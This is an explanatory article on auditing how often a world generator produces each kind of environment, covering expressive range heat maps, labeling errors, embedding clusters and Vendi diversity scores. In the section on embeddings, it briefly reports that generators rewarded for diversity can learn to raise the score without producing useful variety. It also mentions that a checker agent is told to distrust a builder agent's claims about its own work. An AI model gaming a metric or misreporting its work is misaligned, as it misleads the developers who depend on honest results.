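# Measuring and auditing the distribution of worlds a generative environment model produces

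## World generators and the distributions an audit can measure

A world generator is an AI model that produces interactive environments. A person or another program gives it a prompt, usually a short text or an image, and the model returns a setting in which a human player or an AI agent can act and see what follows. People use these models for games, film and design. Developers of AI agents (systems that choose actions in pursuit of a goal) want them because agents learn by practice, and hand-built simulators and licensed video games are scarce. A generator can supply as many practice worlds as its owner will pay for, but the owner then has to find out which kinds of world it produces and how often each appears.

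A world is one generated environment, including its starting state and the way it responds to actions. A rollout is one complete run of an agent or tester through a world. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) formally defines an environment as a set of possible states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, an observation function that determines what the agent perceives, and a reward function that scores what the agent does. Worlds are easier to count without the reward function, since one kitchen can be used for many different tasks.

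### Frames and code

Generators come in two main kinds, which Li and colleagues call neural and symbolic. A neural generator uses a network to compute the world's responses as the agent acts. A symbolic generator computes them from explicit rules, usually program code that a language model wrote beforehand.

The Genie series from Google DeepMind is the best-known example of the neural kind. Genie 2 generated playable 3D environments, each from a single image, and Google DeepMind (2024) presented it as a source of an "endless variety" of them. Genie 3 followed in August 2025. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) describe it in *Genie 3* as a model that turns a text prompt into a world a user can move through in real time, at 24 frames per second, for a few minutes. It computes each frame from the description, the frames so far and the user's latest action. It stores no floor plan, so it doesn't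 determine what is behind a closed door until someone opens it. The user can also type changes during the run, such as a new object or different weather.

*Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced the next version of Genie on October 27, 2026, with sound, more natural human motion and steering by Google's Gemini models. *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash breaks a complicated prompt into steps, monitors the scene and revises the steps if the user intervenes. Gangwar gives two minutes as the limit for a consistent scene, while Google DeepMind's product page, *Genie 4*, gives around a minute of continuous interaction and warns that details can drift. Because Gemini and Genie produce the worlds together, a new version of Gemini could change the mix of worlds an auditor measures even if Genie itself stays the same.

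Agent World Model, a project of the company Snowflake and the University of North Carolina, is an example of the symbolic kind. Unlike Genie's worlds, its worlds are imitation business and consumer applications, such as a shopping site or a travel service, that an agent operates by calling software tools. *Agent World Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts from 100 names of popular web domains and has a language model propose scenarios. For each scenario, the model then writes ten tasks, a database filled with sample records, the code for the tools, and checks that compare the database before and after the agent's attempt. If any code fails to run, the model gets the error message and tries again, up to five times. This process produced 1,000 environments with 10,000 tasks.

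An auditor can read the database of a world of this second kind, along with the rules for changing it. With a frame-by-frame world, the auditor can read only rollouts, and so has to explore even a single world by sampling some of the paths an agent might take.

### Training agents in generated worlds

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) reports what it calls the first preliminary example of an agent learning inside Genie 3. SIMA 2 is a Google DeepMind agent that takes in video frames and outputs keyboard and mouse commands. One Gemini model sets a task that looks achievable from the current state, the agent attempts it, and another Gemini model scores the video of the attempt from 0 to 100. The team then trains the agent on these scored attempts. The agent trained in urban worlds and was tested in natural ones, on tasks that mostly involved navigation, such as finding a lollipop in a candy store.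 Scores rose on nearly all the training tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the test tasks.

The same team points out that rewording the prompt of the task-setting model changes the distribution of tasks, and so changes the data the agent learns from. Genie 3 does not choose the tasks. Parker-Holder and Fruchter explain that it receives the agent's actions but not the agent's goal. The distributions of tasks and worlds therefore have separate causes, and an auditor has to examine both.

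Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) already uses worlds made of code on a larger scale. Wang and colleagues ran 1,024 environment instances at every training step. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large language model, describes one pipeline that builds coding environments from real software issues and another that synthesizes environments for agents working in a terminal.

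### Why sampling replaces review

At the costs Wang and colleagues report, generating a thousand environments would cost about $570. Their environments average 1,985 lines each, so a thousand would contain about two million lines of code, which would be expensive to read.

Automated reviewers do part of the reading. In *Gym-Anything* (2026), a system that turns existing software into agent environments, a second agent checks each new environment against a list and is told to distrust the first agent's claims about its own work. *WorldAuditBench* (2026), a benchmark for 3D worlds, has 213 inspection tasks in 13 environments. Automated inspectors still miss many anomalies. In *Efficient Multimodal Agents for Auditing 3D Worlds* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon triggered 85.0% of the anomalies and recognized 61.3% of those it triggered, or about half of the total. A small model trained for the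 job triggered 65.7% and recognized 19.0% of those, or about one in eight overall.

"Audit" in those titles means looking for faults inside one world. Even a perfect audit of this kind would not measure how common a feature is across worlds, because ten thousand kitchens can each pass inspection while all having the same electric stove. Inspection also covers only worlds that already exist, and next month's training run will draw new ones. An owner can instead study a random sample of worlds and infer what the generator tends to produce.

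The proportions affect what agents learn. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) assembled 200 environments from earlier work and trained agents on increasing numbers of environment types while keeping total compute constant. Performance did not rise steadily with the number of types, and at some sizes it fell. In a related test with image-based environments, a model trained on the whole mix averaged 43.2, compared with 48.4 for models that each trained on a single environment. The study used a fixed collection rather than the output of a promptable generator, but its results are evidence against the idea that more variety always helps, and they give developers a practical reason to measure their mix.

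### What developers publish about the spread

Public descriptions of the Genie models claim enormous range. Parker-Holder and Fruchter write of an "unprecedented diversity" of environments and an "unlimited curriculum" for agents, and Ball and Spencer (2025) used the same phrases in the abstract of a workshop talk, *Genie 3*. The Genie 4 product page claims "an unlimited range of realistic environments". None of these texts gives a sample size, a count of the kinds of world generated, or an estimate of how often any kind appears. Google DeepMind mentions internal safety evaluations before the launch of Genie 4, but these were meant to prevent harmful content.

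The claims may well be true in the sense that the model will generate something for almost any prompt, but the range of worlds it can produce is different from how often it produces each one. A generator that can draw any kitchen may still draw nearly the same one nine times in ten when the prompt just asks for "a kitchen".

Builders of code environments have generally been more open, but Wang and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba's Tongyi team described pipelines of this kind without releasing the pipelines or the environments. Wang and colleagues made their own 1,000 environments public, so anyone can count what is in them, but the set had already been filtered. A classifier kept only scenarios that revolve around creating, reading, updating and deleting records. A second filter removed near-duplicates by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes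 so that similar items lie close together. A cap then limited any category that was crowding out the rest. The language model's raw output was presumably more repetitive.

*SPADE* (2026) is probably the closest thing to a published audit of a generator's output. It analyzed all 3,310 environments from one training run under one set-up and reported diversity scores. A sampled audit would instead draw worlds at random from a stated mix of prompts and report how often each kind appears, with margins of error, next to the mix the designers wanted. As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have released one for either kind of generator. Li and colleagues find the same gap in the research literature, where methods for checking that an environment works correctly are well established but the evaluation of diversity, complexity and fidelity remains under-researched.

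Google DeepMind now offers Genie 4 to some subscribers and through its API, so outsiders could begin an audit without the developers. But they would be sampling with their own prompts, not the ones a training team uses.

### From prompts to experience

A hypothetical company is building a household robot and trains the robot's control software in kitchens produced by a world generator. Before the next training run, the company draws 10,000 kitchen worlds to find out what the generator supplies. All figures in this example are invented.

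Between the company's prompts and what the robot learns from lie several probability distributions. A probability distribution assigns a probability to each possible outcome, and the probabilities add up to 1. In order, the chain runs as follows:

1. The prompt distribution: how often each prompt goes to the generator.
2. The worlds given a prompt: the same words yield different kitchens on different occasions, since the generator uses random numbers.
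3. The output distribution: how often each kind of world comes out once all the prompts and all the randomness are taken together.
4. Filters and curriculum: the rules that discard some worlds and decide when, and how often, the agent trains in the others.
5. The experience distribution: the mix of situations the agent actually meets, which also depends on where it chooses to go.

The first three links fit in one formula. Write $\pi(x)$ for the probability of prompt $x$, and $G(w \mid x)$ for the probability that the generator answers prompt $x$ with world $w$. The output distribution is then an average over prompts:

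$$P(w) = \sum_x \pi(x)\, G(w \mid x)$$

The intended distribution, $Q(w)$, is the mix of worlds the designers want the agent to be prepared for. The generator doesn't determine $Q$, so the company has to write it down, perhaps from a survey of the homes where it hopes to sell the robot.

Suppose the company uses only two prompts, asking for a modern apartment kitchen 70% of the time and a farmhouse kitchen 30% of the time. If gas stoves appear in 10% of the apartment kitchens and 60% of the farmhouse kitchens, they appear in 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 25%, of all the kitchens. Swapping the two prompt frequencies would raise that share to 45% without any change to the generator. The rate at which a model produces gas stoves is therefore defined only for a given set of prompts and the frequency of each.

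If a filter then discards half of the gas kitchens because their flames flicker in an impossible way, and keeps everything else, gas falls from 25 of every 100 worlds to 12.5 of every 87.5, or about 14%. If the survey of homes put the intended share at 40%, the shortfall grows from 15 percentage points in the raw output to about 26 after filtering. The shortfall in the robot's experience may be larger still, since a robot that never turns toward the stove learns little from it.

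### Reading a sample

An audit sample is a set of worlds drawn from a generator to learn about the worlds it produces. The company draws each of its 10,000 worlds by picking a prompt at the frequency used in training, then generating one world from it with fresh random numbers, so the sample follows $P$. If the staff had typed in whatever kitchens came to mind, the sample would mostly have reflected their choices.

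Suppose 2,500 of the 10,000 kitchens have gas stoves. The best estimate of the true share is 25%, and a standard calculation gives a 95% interval of about 24.2% to 25.8%. The 95% is the confidence level, meaning that if the company repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true share.

Counting worlds requires deciding which ones to treat as the same. A world type is a group of worlds treated as the same, either because they share labels such as "gas stove, narrow aisle" or because their embeddings are close together.

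Diversity is how much the worlds in a sample differ from one another, while coverage is the share of a stated reference, such as a list of required conditions, that those worlds include. A sample of castle kitchens, submarine galleys and spaceship canteens would be very diverse but might cover almost none of the rented flats where the robot will work.

Coverage depends heavily on where the list comes from. Zhu and colleagues found that 30 well-chosen environments covered all 72 core abilities on their list, as many as the full pool of 200. But they had made the list by studying that same pool, so the result doesn't measure coverage of abilities that none of the 200 environments requires. Coverage also doesn't measure how often something appears, so one gas stove in 10,000 kitchens is enough for gas stoves to count as covered.

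The confidence level accounts only for chance in which worlds are drawn. If the company's labeling software mistakes some gas stoves for electric ones, the estimate will be too low, and drawing another 10,000 kitchens will narrow the interval without correcting the error.

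## Samples described by chosen features

Game developers have long written programs that build levels automatically. Such a program can generate thousands of levels in minutes, far more than anyone will play, so developers faced the auditing problem early. Most researchers describe the output of these programs with expressive range analysis, which Smith and Whitehead introduced in *Analyzing the Expressive Range of a Level Generator* (2010).

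The analyst picks two or more features that software can score for any level, then generates many levels and scores each one. The scores are plotted on a heat map with one feature on each axis, where each cell's color shows how many levels fell there. Clusters show what the generator makes often, and gaps show what it makes rarely or never. The analyst can then change one of the generator's settings, repeat the process and compare the two maps.

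### Ten thousand platform levels

Smith and Whitehead tried the method on Launchpad, their level generator for 2D platform games in the style of Super Mario World. Launchpad composes a rhythm of player actions, such as three short hops, and then picks a piece of terrain for each action. They generated 10,000 levels and scored them on linearity and leniency.

Linearity measures how closely the platforms follow a straight line. If a level has $n$ platforms with midpoints at heights $y_i$, and the best-fitting line passes those points at heights $\hat{y}_i$, the raw score is the average distance from the line:

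$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |y_i - \hat{y}_i|$$

Smith and Whitehead rescaled this to run from 0 to 1, where 0 means a perfectly straight level. Leniency is cruder. A gap, an enemy or a fall counts +1, a spring or a crushing block +0.5, a moving platform −0.5, and a jump with no gap under it −1. High scores mean unforgiving levels. The researchers chose the weights based on their intuition about what hurts a player.

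The heat map showed a strong bias toward straight levels, which surprised Launchpad's designers. They attributed it to a late change that made Launchpad slightly more likely to pick a component again once it had picked it. They had wanted levels with visible patterns, but a run of identical upward jumps forms a ramp, which is a straight line. They wrote that without the analysis they "never would have realized" how far the effects of such a small change reached.

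The maps also changed with the settings and with filtering. Denser rhythms gave straighter levels, because more actions meant more chances to repeat a component, and evenly spaced rhythms gave more variety than irregular ones. Only about 100 of the 10,000 levels did well on Launchpad's built-in quality tests. The test for following a straight path left mostly straight levels, while the test for the right mix of components preserved a good range of both features. The kitchen company from the earlier example would likewise want one map of the raw output and another of the output that passes its filters.

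Smith and Whitehead advise against scoring features that the user sets as inputs. If a prompt asks for a gas stove, the share of kitchens with gas stoves mostly measures how well the generator follows prompts. Aisle width is better evidence of the generator's own tendencies if no prompt mentions it.

### More than two features

A heat map shows only two features, so a generator can look varied on both while hardly varying on a third. *Expanding Expressive Range* (Summerville, 2018) addresses this with a corner plot, a grid with a histogram of each feature along the diagonal and a heat map for every pair of features beside it. The paper aimed partly to reduce reliance on "cherry-picking-prone" methods, and displaying every pair makes it harder for an analyst to show only the flattering one. But $n$ features form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so ten features need 45 heat maps.

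A generator can produce every pair of features and still miss a combination of three. Suppose a kitchen can have any of three features: a gas stove, a narrow aisle and a child in the room. The generator produces only kitchens with none of these features or exactly two, and makes the four combinations equally often. A heat map of any two features will then show a quarter of the kitchens in each cell. But no kitchen will have all three features, which is the combination a safety engineer would most want the robot to practice with.

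Withington and Tokarchuk (2023), in *The Right Variety*, complain that researchers often reuse linearity and leniency without giving a reason, and sometimes keep the names but change the calculation. One study that reused leniency, for example, calculated it as the number of rewards minus the number of enemies. Withington and Tokarchuk propose three criteria for choosing a pair of features. First, good levels should be spread evenly over the map, so that a generator isn't rewarded for reaching regions full of unplayable ones. Second, the two features should correlate little with each other, since otherwise generators can't reach much of the map. Third, the pair should account for as much as possible of the variation in the other candidate features, though this criterion can't cover features that nobody has listed as candidates. They used these criteria to rank more than 150 pairs on 9,015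 Super Mario levels.

Hervé and colleagues developed another extension, generative shift analysis, on programs that build settlements in the game Minecraft. Bazzaz and Cooper (2025) explain in *Level Generation with Constrained Expressive Range* that it examines how the output distribution changes when someone alters the generator or its settings, whereas ordinary expressive range analysis scores a fixed set of outputs.

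### Filling the empty cells

An empty cell in a heat map may mean that the generator can't make such a level, or that it makes one so rarely that none appeared in the sample. Bazzaz and Cooper found a way to distinguish the two cases for one kind of generator. They mapped 2,302 short segments of Super Mario levels by density (the number of tiles that aren't background) and difficulty (the number of tiles with enemies or hazards). For each cell with fewer than ten levels, they then used a generator called Sturgeon to try to produce a level with exactly that density and difficulty.

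Sturgeon treats level design as a logic problem, in which every small patch of tiles must match a pattern from the example levels. It can report when no level satisfies all the constraints. Bazzaz and Cooper ran it for 12 hours with each of three sets of pattern rules. The strictest rules produced a level in 177 of 200 attempts, failed twice and timed out on the other 21. The loosest succeeded in 313 of 315 attempts and never timed out, but they allowed odder levels, with pipes in unusual places. Random generation with the same rules covered much less of the map.

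A similar approach might work for worlds made of code, if an auditor can state the missing feature as a constraint on the program or its database. A frame-by-frame generator has no solver. The auditor can prompt it for a narrow kitchen with a gas stove, but if none appears, the prompt might just have been bad. Once someone has filled cells on purpose, the counts in those cells no longer measure how often the generator makes such worlds without being steered.

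### Features read by another model

Launchpad stores each level as a list of components, so its features can be read directly from the data. A neural world generator outputs video, so another model has to identify features such as whether a stove is gas. Features are easier to extract from worlds made of code, but a language model or a person still has to judge what kind of business a database describes.

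Boucher, Smith and Telliel (2024), in *Axes of Characterizing Generative Systems*, identify two problems with using expressive range analysis on generative AI. The analyst must choose prompts to represent a general-purpose model and find features that stay meaningful across very different outputs. Researchers studying sound generators have run into both problems.

In *Expressive Range Characterization of Open Text-to-Audio Models*, Morse, Naderi and colleagues (2025) dealt with the first by fixing the prompt and treating each combination of model and prompt as a separate small generator. They gave the prompt "thunder" to two models 100 times each, then plotted when the loudest moment in each clip came and how far it stood out from the average. Stable Audio Open usually produced a sharp thunderclap in the first two seconds. MMAudio rarely produced a distinct thunderclap, and it added rain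 in the clips the researchers listened to.

These two features worked for thunder because the researchers had listened first. When they tried the same features on five other kinds of sound, they learned something useful only about helicopters, where one model tended to produce fly-bys. So they switched to general measures of pitch, loudness and timbre, which work for any sound but are harder to interpret. Stable Audio Open's clips varied in pitch 1.69 times as much as a reference set of real recordings. That could mean the generator is rich, but the researchers warn that a model will also appear to have a wide range if it sometimes produces something else for the prompt "sound of dog". Similarly, the kitchen company's 10,000 kitchens will appear more varied than they are if some of them are really bathrooms.

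*MADlibs* (Keating, Schaffer and colleagues, 2026) compared five prompting strategies, from a blank prompt to randomly filled sentence templates, drawing 10,000 prompts from each for three music models. Other software then detected the key, tempo, instruments and loudness of every track. With the blank prompt excluded, two strategies typically differed about a quarter as much as two models did. One strategy had only 64 possible prompts, yet gave much the same mix of keys and instruments as the more varied ones. One of the models, ACE-Step, rarely produced some keys under any strategy, which is better evidence of a real gap in its output than missing keys under a single prompt would be.

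In the most recent example from 3D environments, *EmbodiedWorld-200K*, Feng, Tang and colleagues (2026) cut footage from 150 games into about 215,000 short segments for training agents to navigate. They chart the segments by game genre, scene type, camera viewpoint, art style and other attributes, and call the distribution "broad and well-balanced" on every attribute they examined. A developer could chart a generator's worlds in the same way. But balance has to be judged against a reference, and an even split between first-person and third-person views is only desirable if the agent will need both equally. Separate charts also don't show how attributes combine, so they could look the same even if all the indoor scenes were in first person.

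Some of the numbers also depend on how the researchers defined the feature. The segments average 9.98 actions each, but Feng and colleagues chose the distance that counts as one action partly to keep the sequences at a convenient length for training. A shorter distance would have yielded longer sequences from the same footage.

A vision-language model wrote the navigation instructions for these segments, and Feng and colleagues checked them where they could. If a movement instruction had the character going left while the recovered camera path went right, they removed it from that set. The camera path can't be used to check art style labels, so testing those would take a person, or at least a second model.

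### A labeler's errors in the kitchen map

Labeling errors can change the pattern on a heat map as well as the totals. Suppose that 2,000 of the company's 10,000 kitchens have narrow aisles, and that the generator never puts a gas stove in any of them. The labeling software measures the aisles perfectly, but it labels only 90% of gas stoves correctly and labels 5% of electric stoves as gas.

| Kind of kitchen | True count | Count after labeling |
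|---|---|---|
| Narrow aisle, gas stove | 0 | 100 |
| Narrow aisle, electric stove | 2,000 | 1,900 |
| Wide aisle, gas stove | 2,500 | 2,525 |
| Wide aisle, electric stove | 5,500 | 5,475 |

The overall share of gas stoves is measured at 26.25%, close to the true 25%, because the missed stoves and false alarms nearly cancel out. Checking only the total would therefore not reveal the labeler's errors. Those errors hide the one real gap in the map by wrongly placing 100 kitchens there.

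If the company knows the error rates, it can work backward. Write $q$ for the labeled share, $s$ for the share of gas stoves that the labeler recognizes and $f$ for the share of electric stoves it mistakes for gas. The true share is then

$$p = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

This gives (0.2625 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 25%, for all the kitchens and, correctly, zero for the narrow ones. But the company has to estimate the error rates by hand. If its staff check 200 electric stoves and find 10 mislabeled, the 95% interval for $f$ runs from about 2.4% to 9%. At the low end, the formula gives an estimate of about 60 real gas stoves in the narrow kitchens, so the company can't establish from the correction alone that the cell is empty.

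It would be quicker to inspect the 100 flagged kitchens. Since the labeler recognizes most gas stoves, any sizable group of real gas stoves would show up among them. This only works if the labeler recognizes stoves as reliably in narrow kitchens as in wide ones, and it might not, because a cramped view may hide the burners.

Comparisons between generated and real material have the same weakness. Keating and colleagues sensibly used the same model to tag instruments in their generated tracks and in the human-made ones. If the tagger does better than guessing and has the same error rates on both, the measured difference in how often an instrument appears will be smaller than the true one but in the same direction. If the tagger does worse on synthetic audio, its errors could account for some or all of the measured difference.

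### Oatmeal and unmeasured differences

Even perfect labels cover only the features someone thought to label. Smith and Whitehead could report that Launchpad can't build levels with branching paths or hidden areas to explore because they had written the algorithm. Their heat map doesn't show this limitation, since it plots only linearity and leniency. With a neural generator, nobody can find such exclusions by reading the code, so the only protection is to measure more features, preferably chosen by people who know what the agent will face.

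The opposite failure is a map full of differences that don't matter. Kate Compton, who worked on the game Spore, called this the problem of the 10,000 bowls of oatmeal, which she discussed in a talk reported by the trade publication Game Developer. Boris the Brave (2026) explains in *oatmeal spice* that every bowl is unique, but that doesn't make the bowls interesting.

For example, suppose a generator gives a kitchen 400 floor tiles, each independently red or white with equal probability. There are $2^{400}$ possible floors, a number with 121 digits, so the generator will practically never repeat one. An analyst who scored each tile as a separate feature would find enormous variety, but about 95% of the floors will be between 45% and 55% red and will look like the same speckled floor to anyone walking in.

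Boris the Brave suggests increasing variety by removing content. If every kitchen contains the same forty utensils, randomly scattered, leaving most of them out of each kitchen may increase variety more than adding another utensil would. This changes the generator, but an auditor still needs to know which features matter. *Why Oatmeal is Cheap* (2023) acknowledges that expressive range analysis is useful "provided metrics are chosen with care".

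One way to take that care is to ask players. *Evaluating content generators*, a textbook chapter by Shaker, Smith and Yannakakis, presents questionnaires alongside expressive range plots. According to *The Right Variety*, Summerville and colleagues found strong correlations between common features and players' experience, while Marino and colleagues found much weaker ones. *Comparing PCG metrics with Human Evaluation in Minecraft Settlement Generation*, by Hervé and Salge, found a significant correlation between such features and people's ratings of generated settlements.

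When generated kitchens are used to train a robot, they should be compared by whether they call for different behavior. A drawer may be harder to pull in one of two kitchens that look identical, while a change of wallpaper may teach the robot nothing new. Features taken from rollouts, such as how long the robot needs or where it gets stuck, capture these differences better than features of the scenery. Bazzaz and Cooper similarly rated game levels by the length of the player's path plus the number of jumps, though they don't treat the score as a definitive measure of quality.

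Another approach is to let software find the features. In *Compressing and Comparing the Generative Spaces of Procedural Content Generators* (2022), Withington and Tokarchuk used standard statistical methods to reduce whole levels from three games to two dimensions, without choosing features first. They then tested whether levels close together on the resulting map also had similar scores on familiar features, such as the number of enemies. The results were promising but varied from game to game. In *Visualising Generative Spaces Using Convolutional Neural Network Embeddings* (2022), the same researchers trained a neural network to predict four chosen features and built the map from its internal numbers, or embeddings. This worked well in some settings, but was inconsistent between the two games tested and sometimes failed altogether.

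Both studies tested their learned maps against chosen features, and the second also used those features for training. The tests can therefore show that a map preserves differences people already knew to look for, but not whether it captures differences nobody had named.

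## Samples mapped by embeddings and diversity scores

Embeddings let an analyst compare worlds without first listing the features that matter. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embedding vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The analyst can use these similarities to group worlds, remove near-copies or score the diversity of a whole sample.

### First frames, videos, code and task text

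An embedding network takes an image, a video or a piece of text, so the analyst has to choose what will represent each world. For a frame-by-frame generator, the easiest choice is the first frame, since nobody has to play the world to get it. But two worlds can open with the same view of a kitchen and have different rooms behind the door.

A video of a rollout shows more, but it also depends on the tester's route. The embeddings of two walks in opposite directions around one kitchen may be as far apart as those of walks around two different kitchens. The company from the earlier example could run the same scripted moves in every kitchen, but in some the robot would hit a wall early and face it for the rest of the video.

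Most neural generators provide only pixels. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 200 works on such models and found that only 6 of the 163 papers describing an implementation provided a way to query objects or physical parameters while the world was running. A world made of code comes with its source, database and task text, and two worlds can be similar in one of these but different in another. For example, two shops can run on nearly identical code but have entirely different tasks, and a language model can write the same shop twice with different variable names.

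### Clusters and near-duplicates

The analyst finds world types in a sample by running a clustering algorithm on the embeddings. A common one, k-means, places $k$ points among the embeddings, assigns each embedding to the nearest point, moves each point to the average of the embeddings assigned to it, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. Someone then looks at worlds from the middle and the edge of each cluster and names the cluster, for example "narrow galley kitchens".

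K-means returns as many clusters as the analyst specifies, whether or not the worlds fall into groups, so the number of clusters isn't evidence of how many groups exist. The share of worlds in each cluster is more useful, once a person has checked that the cluster contains one kind of world. Even then, the shares look more certain than they are, because the algorithm fitted the cluster boundaries to the same sample. The company can avoid this by forming the clusters with 5,000 of its kitchens and measuring the shares on the other 5,000.

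Near-duplicate filters use the same similarities. A filter goes through the kitchens in order and drops any that are too similar to one it has already kept, say with a similarity above 0.95. The result can depend on the order. Suppose kitchen B is above the threshold with both A and C, but A and C are just below it with each other. The filter keeps both A and C if it starts with A, but only B if it starts with B.

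An auditor should count duplicates before removing them, because they are the evidence that a generator repeats itself. If 9,000 of the company's 10,000 kitchens were copies of one another and the other 1,000 were all different, the filter would leave 1,001 kitchens. The repeated kitchen would fall from 90% of the sample to about 0.1%. The filtered set might well be better for training, but it would no longer reflect what the generator tends to produce.

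Builders of code environments use these tools mainly to keep their training sets varied. Agent World Model, with the embedding filter and category cap described earlier, removes repeats after the language model has proposed them. AgentScaler does its grouping beforehand. According to *SPADE*, it links more than 30,000 real APIs (the interfaces through which programs call one another) by the similarity of their parameters, splits this network into more than 1,000 domains, and builds simulated tools for each. EvoEnv gives its generator a bonus for environments with novel embeddings. This is risky for an auditor because a generator can learn to raise the score without producing useful variety. *SPADE* cites work by Ivison (2026) in which explicit diversity rewards failed in this way.

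EnvScaler, like Agent World Model, synthesizes tool environments as programs. SPADE compares its results with those of both systems, as well as AgentScaler and a separate system called Agent-World. The comparison uses the trained agents' benchmark scores, so it doesn't show which system's worlds are more varied.

### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng introduced a measure that needs no cluster boundaries in *The Vendi Score* (2022). They took the idea from ecology, where researchers express diversity as an effective number of species. A forest with two equally common species has an effective number of 2. If 99% of the trees are oaks, the number is close to 1, even if the remaining 1% includes a hundred other species. When species $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of the forest, the effective number is

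$$\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\right)$$

The expression inside the parentheses is the Shannon entropy of the shares. It is largest when all species are equally common, in which case the formula returns the number of species.

The worlds aren't sorted into species, so the Vendi score needs a substitute for the species' shares. For $n$ worlds, the analyst builds an $n \times n$ matrix $K$, where $K_{ij}$ is the similarity between worlds $i$ and $j$. Every world has a similarity of 1 with itself, so the diagonal of $K/n$ sums to 1.

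The next step uses the eigenvalues of $K/n$. A matrix turns most directions, but it only stretches or shrinks certain special ones, and an eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. The eigenvalues of any matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal, which here is 1. Cosine similarity also guarantees that none of them is negative. The eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ therefore behave like shares, and the ecologists' formula applies to them:

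$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

Take three worlds, of which the first two are identical and the third has nothing in common with them:

$$\frac{K}{3} = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix multiplies the direction (1, 1, 0) by 2/3 and the direction (0, 0, 1) by 1/3, and it maps (1, −1, 0) to zero. Its eigenvalues are therefore 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The first two are the shares of the two kinds of world, and the zero adds nothing to the entropy. The entropy is about 0.637, so the score is $e^{0.637}$, or about 1.89. The score is below 2 because one kind is twice as common as the other.

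If the third world instead has a similarity of 0.5 with the others, the nonzero eigenvalues become about 0.79 and 0.21, and the score drops to 1.67. This calculation doesn't require deciding whether the third world belongs to the same type as the others.

*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to a family of versions that give rare kinds more or less weight. The order-2 version is 1 divided by the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which comes to 1/(4/9 + 1/9), or 1.8, in the first example. Jalali, Li and Farnia proposed the same quantity as the Rényi Kernel Entropy score, or RKE, to measure how many modes (clusters of similar outputs) a generator produces. It is cheap to calculate. *Towards a Scalable Reference-Free Evaluation of Generative Models* (2024) notes that it requires no eigenvalues, because the sum of their squares equals the sum of the squared entries of $K/n$:

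$$\mathrm{RKE} = \frac{n^2}{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}$$

In words, RKE is 1 divided by the average squared similarity over all pairs of worlds, including each world paired with itself.

Both versions give little weight to rare types. The sample with 9,000 identical kitchens and 1,000 different ones has 1,001 kinds of kitchen. If different kinds have a similarity of 0, its Vendi score is about 2.8 and its RKE about 1.2. A sample with three equally common kinds of kitchen would score 3 on both.

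### How many worlds the scores need

Neither score can exceed the number of worlds in the sample, because $n$ worlds have only $n$ eigenvalues. A sample that is small relative to the generator's variety therefore scores too low. For RKE the size of the error is easy to estimate. Suppose a generator makes $M$ equally common types with nothing in common. The self-pairs contribute $1/n$ to the average squared similarity, and the other pairs contribute about $(1 - 1/n)/M$. The score should then come out near these values:

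| True number of types | Sample of 24 | Sample of 1,000 | Sample of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.3 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 19.5 | 91 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 23.5 | 500 | 909 |
| 10,000 | 23.9 | 909 | 5,000 |

Leaving out the self-pairs removes most of this error, but the estimate then depends on how many of the remaining pairs match. A sample of 24 has 276 pairs, so with 1,000 types most samples would contain no match.

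The original Vendi score requires the full set of eigenvalues. *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?* (2024) explains that calculating them takes a great deal of computation beyond a few tens of thousands of items, so researchers often use fewer than 10,000. The paper found that samples of this size are large enough for the score to converge if the similarity function has a bounded number of dimensions. With a Gaussian function, in which similarity falls with distance along a bell curve, the number of dimensions is infinite and the score did not converge in the experiments. As a remedy, the paper proposes a truncated score, which existing fast approximations can estimate reliably.

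Cosine similarity has only as many dimensions as the embedding has numbers, which limits the Vendi score. With an embedding of 384 numbers, $K/n$ has at most 384 nonzero eigenvalues, so the score can't exceed 384 for a sample of any size. A generator with 10,000 types would get a stable score that was far too low.

Margins of error are also harder to calculate for diversity scores than for a simple share. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026), a study of vibe coding (making software by describing it to an AI model), gives 73 websites an order-2 diversity score of 12.0. The study avoided the bootstrap, a common way to estimate uncertainty, because resampling with replacement creates artificial duplicates that lower the score. Leaving out one site at a time gave a 95% interval of 9.1 to 15.0, while repeatedly drawing 66 of the 73 without replacement gave 11.0 to 12.8. The study reports both because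 neither method is standard for such scores.

### SPADE's audit of 3,310 environments

SPADE, released in August 2026, trains one language model as both a designer, which writes games as Python programs, and an agent, which learns by playing them. The designer bases each game on a document from a collection of 15,000 math and science texts and can also consult a memory of earlier games. Its reward is highest for games that the agent wins about half the time and that become easier with a hint.

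The team embedded the text of all 3,310 environments from the main run with a small network, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, and calculated Vendi scores for batches of 24. To calibrate the scale, they scored batches whose variety they already knew. Twenty-four copies of one environment scored 1.0, batches from a single subject scored 14.8 to 16.5, and batches mixed from the whole run scored 21.3. Batches from individual training steps averaged 20.8 early in the run and 21.0 near the end, so the designer's output did not become noticeably more repetitive.

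In 97 of the 100 logged steps, every environment had a starting state that the run had not produced before. All 3,310 programs were different, although a one-character change is enough to count as a difference. They had only 2,388 distinct starting states, so more than 900 programs shared a starting state with another. Many of these repeats may have occurred within a single step, where a comparison with earlier steps would miss them. The designer had drawn on 1,513 distinct documents.

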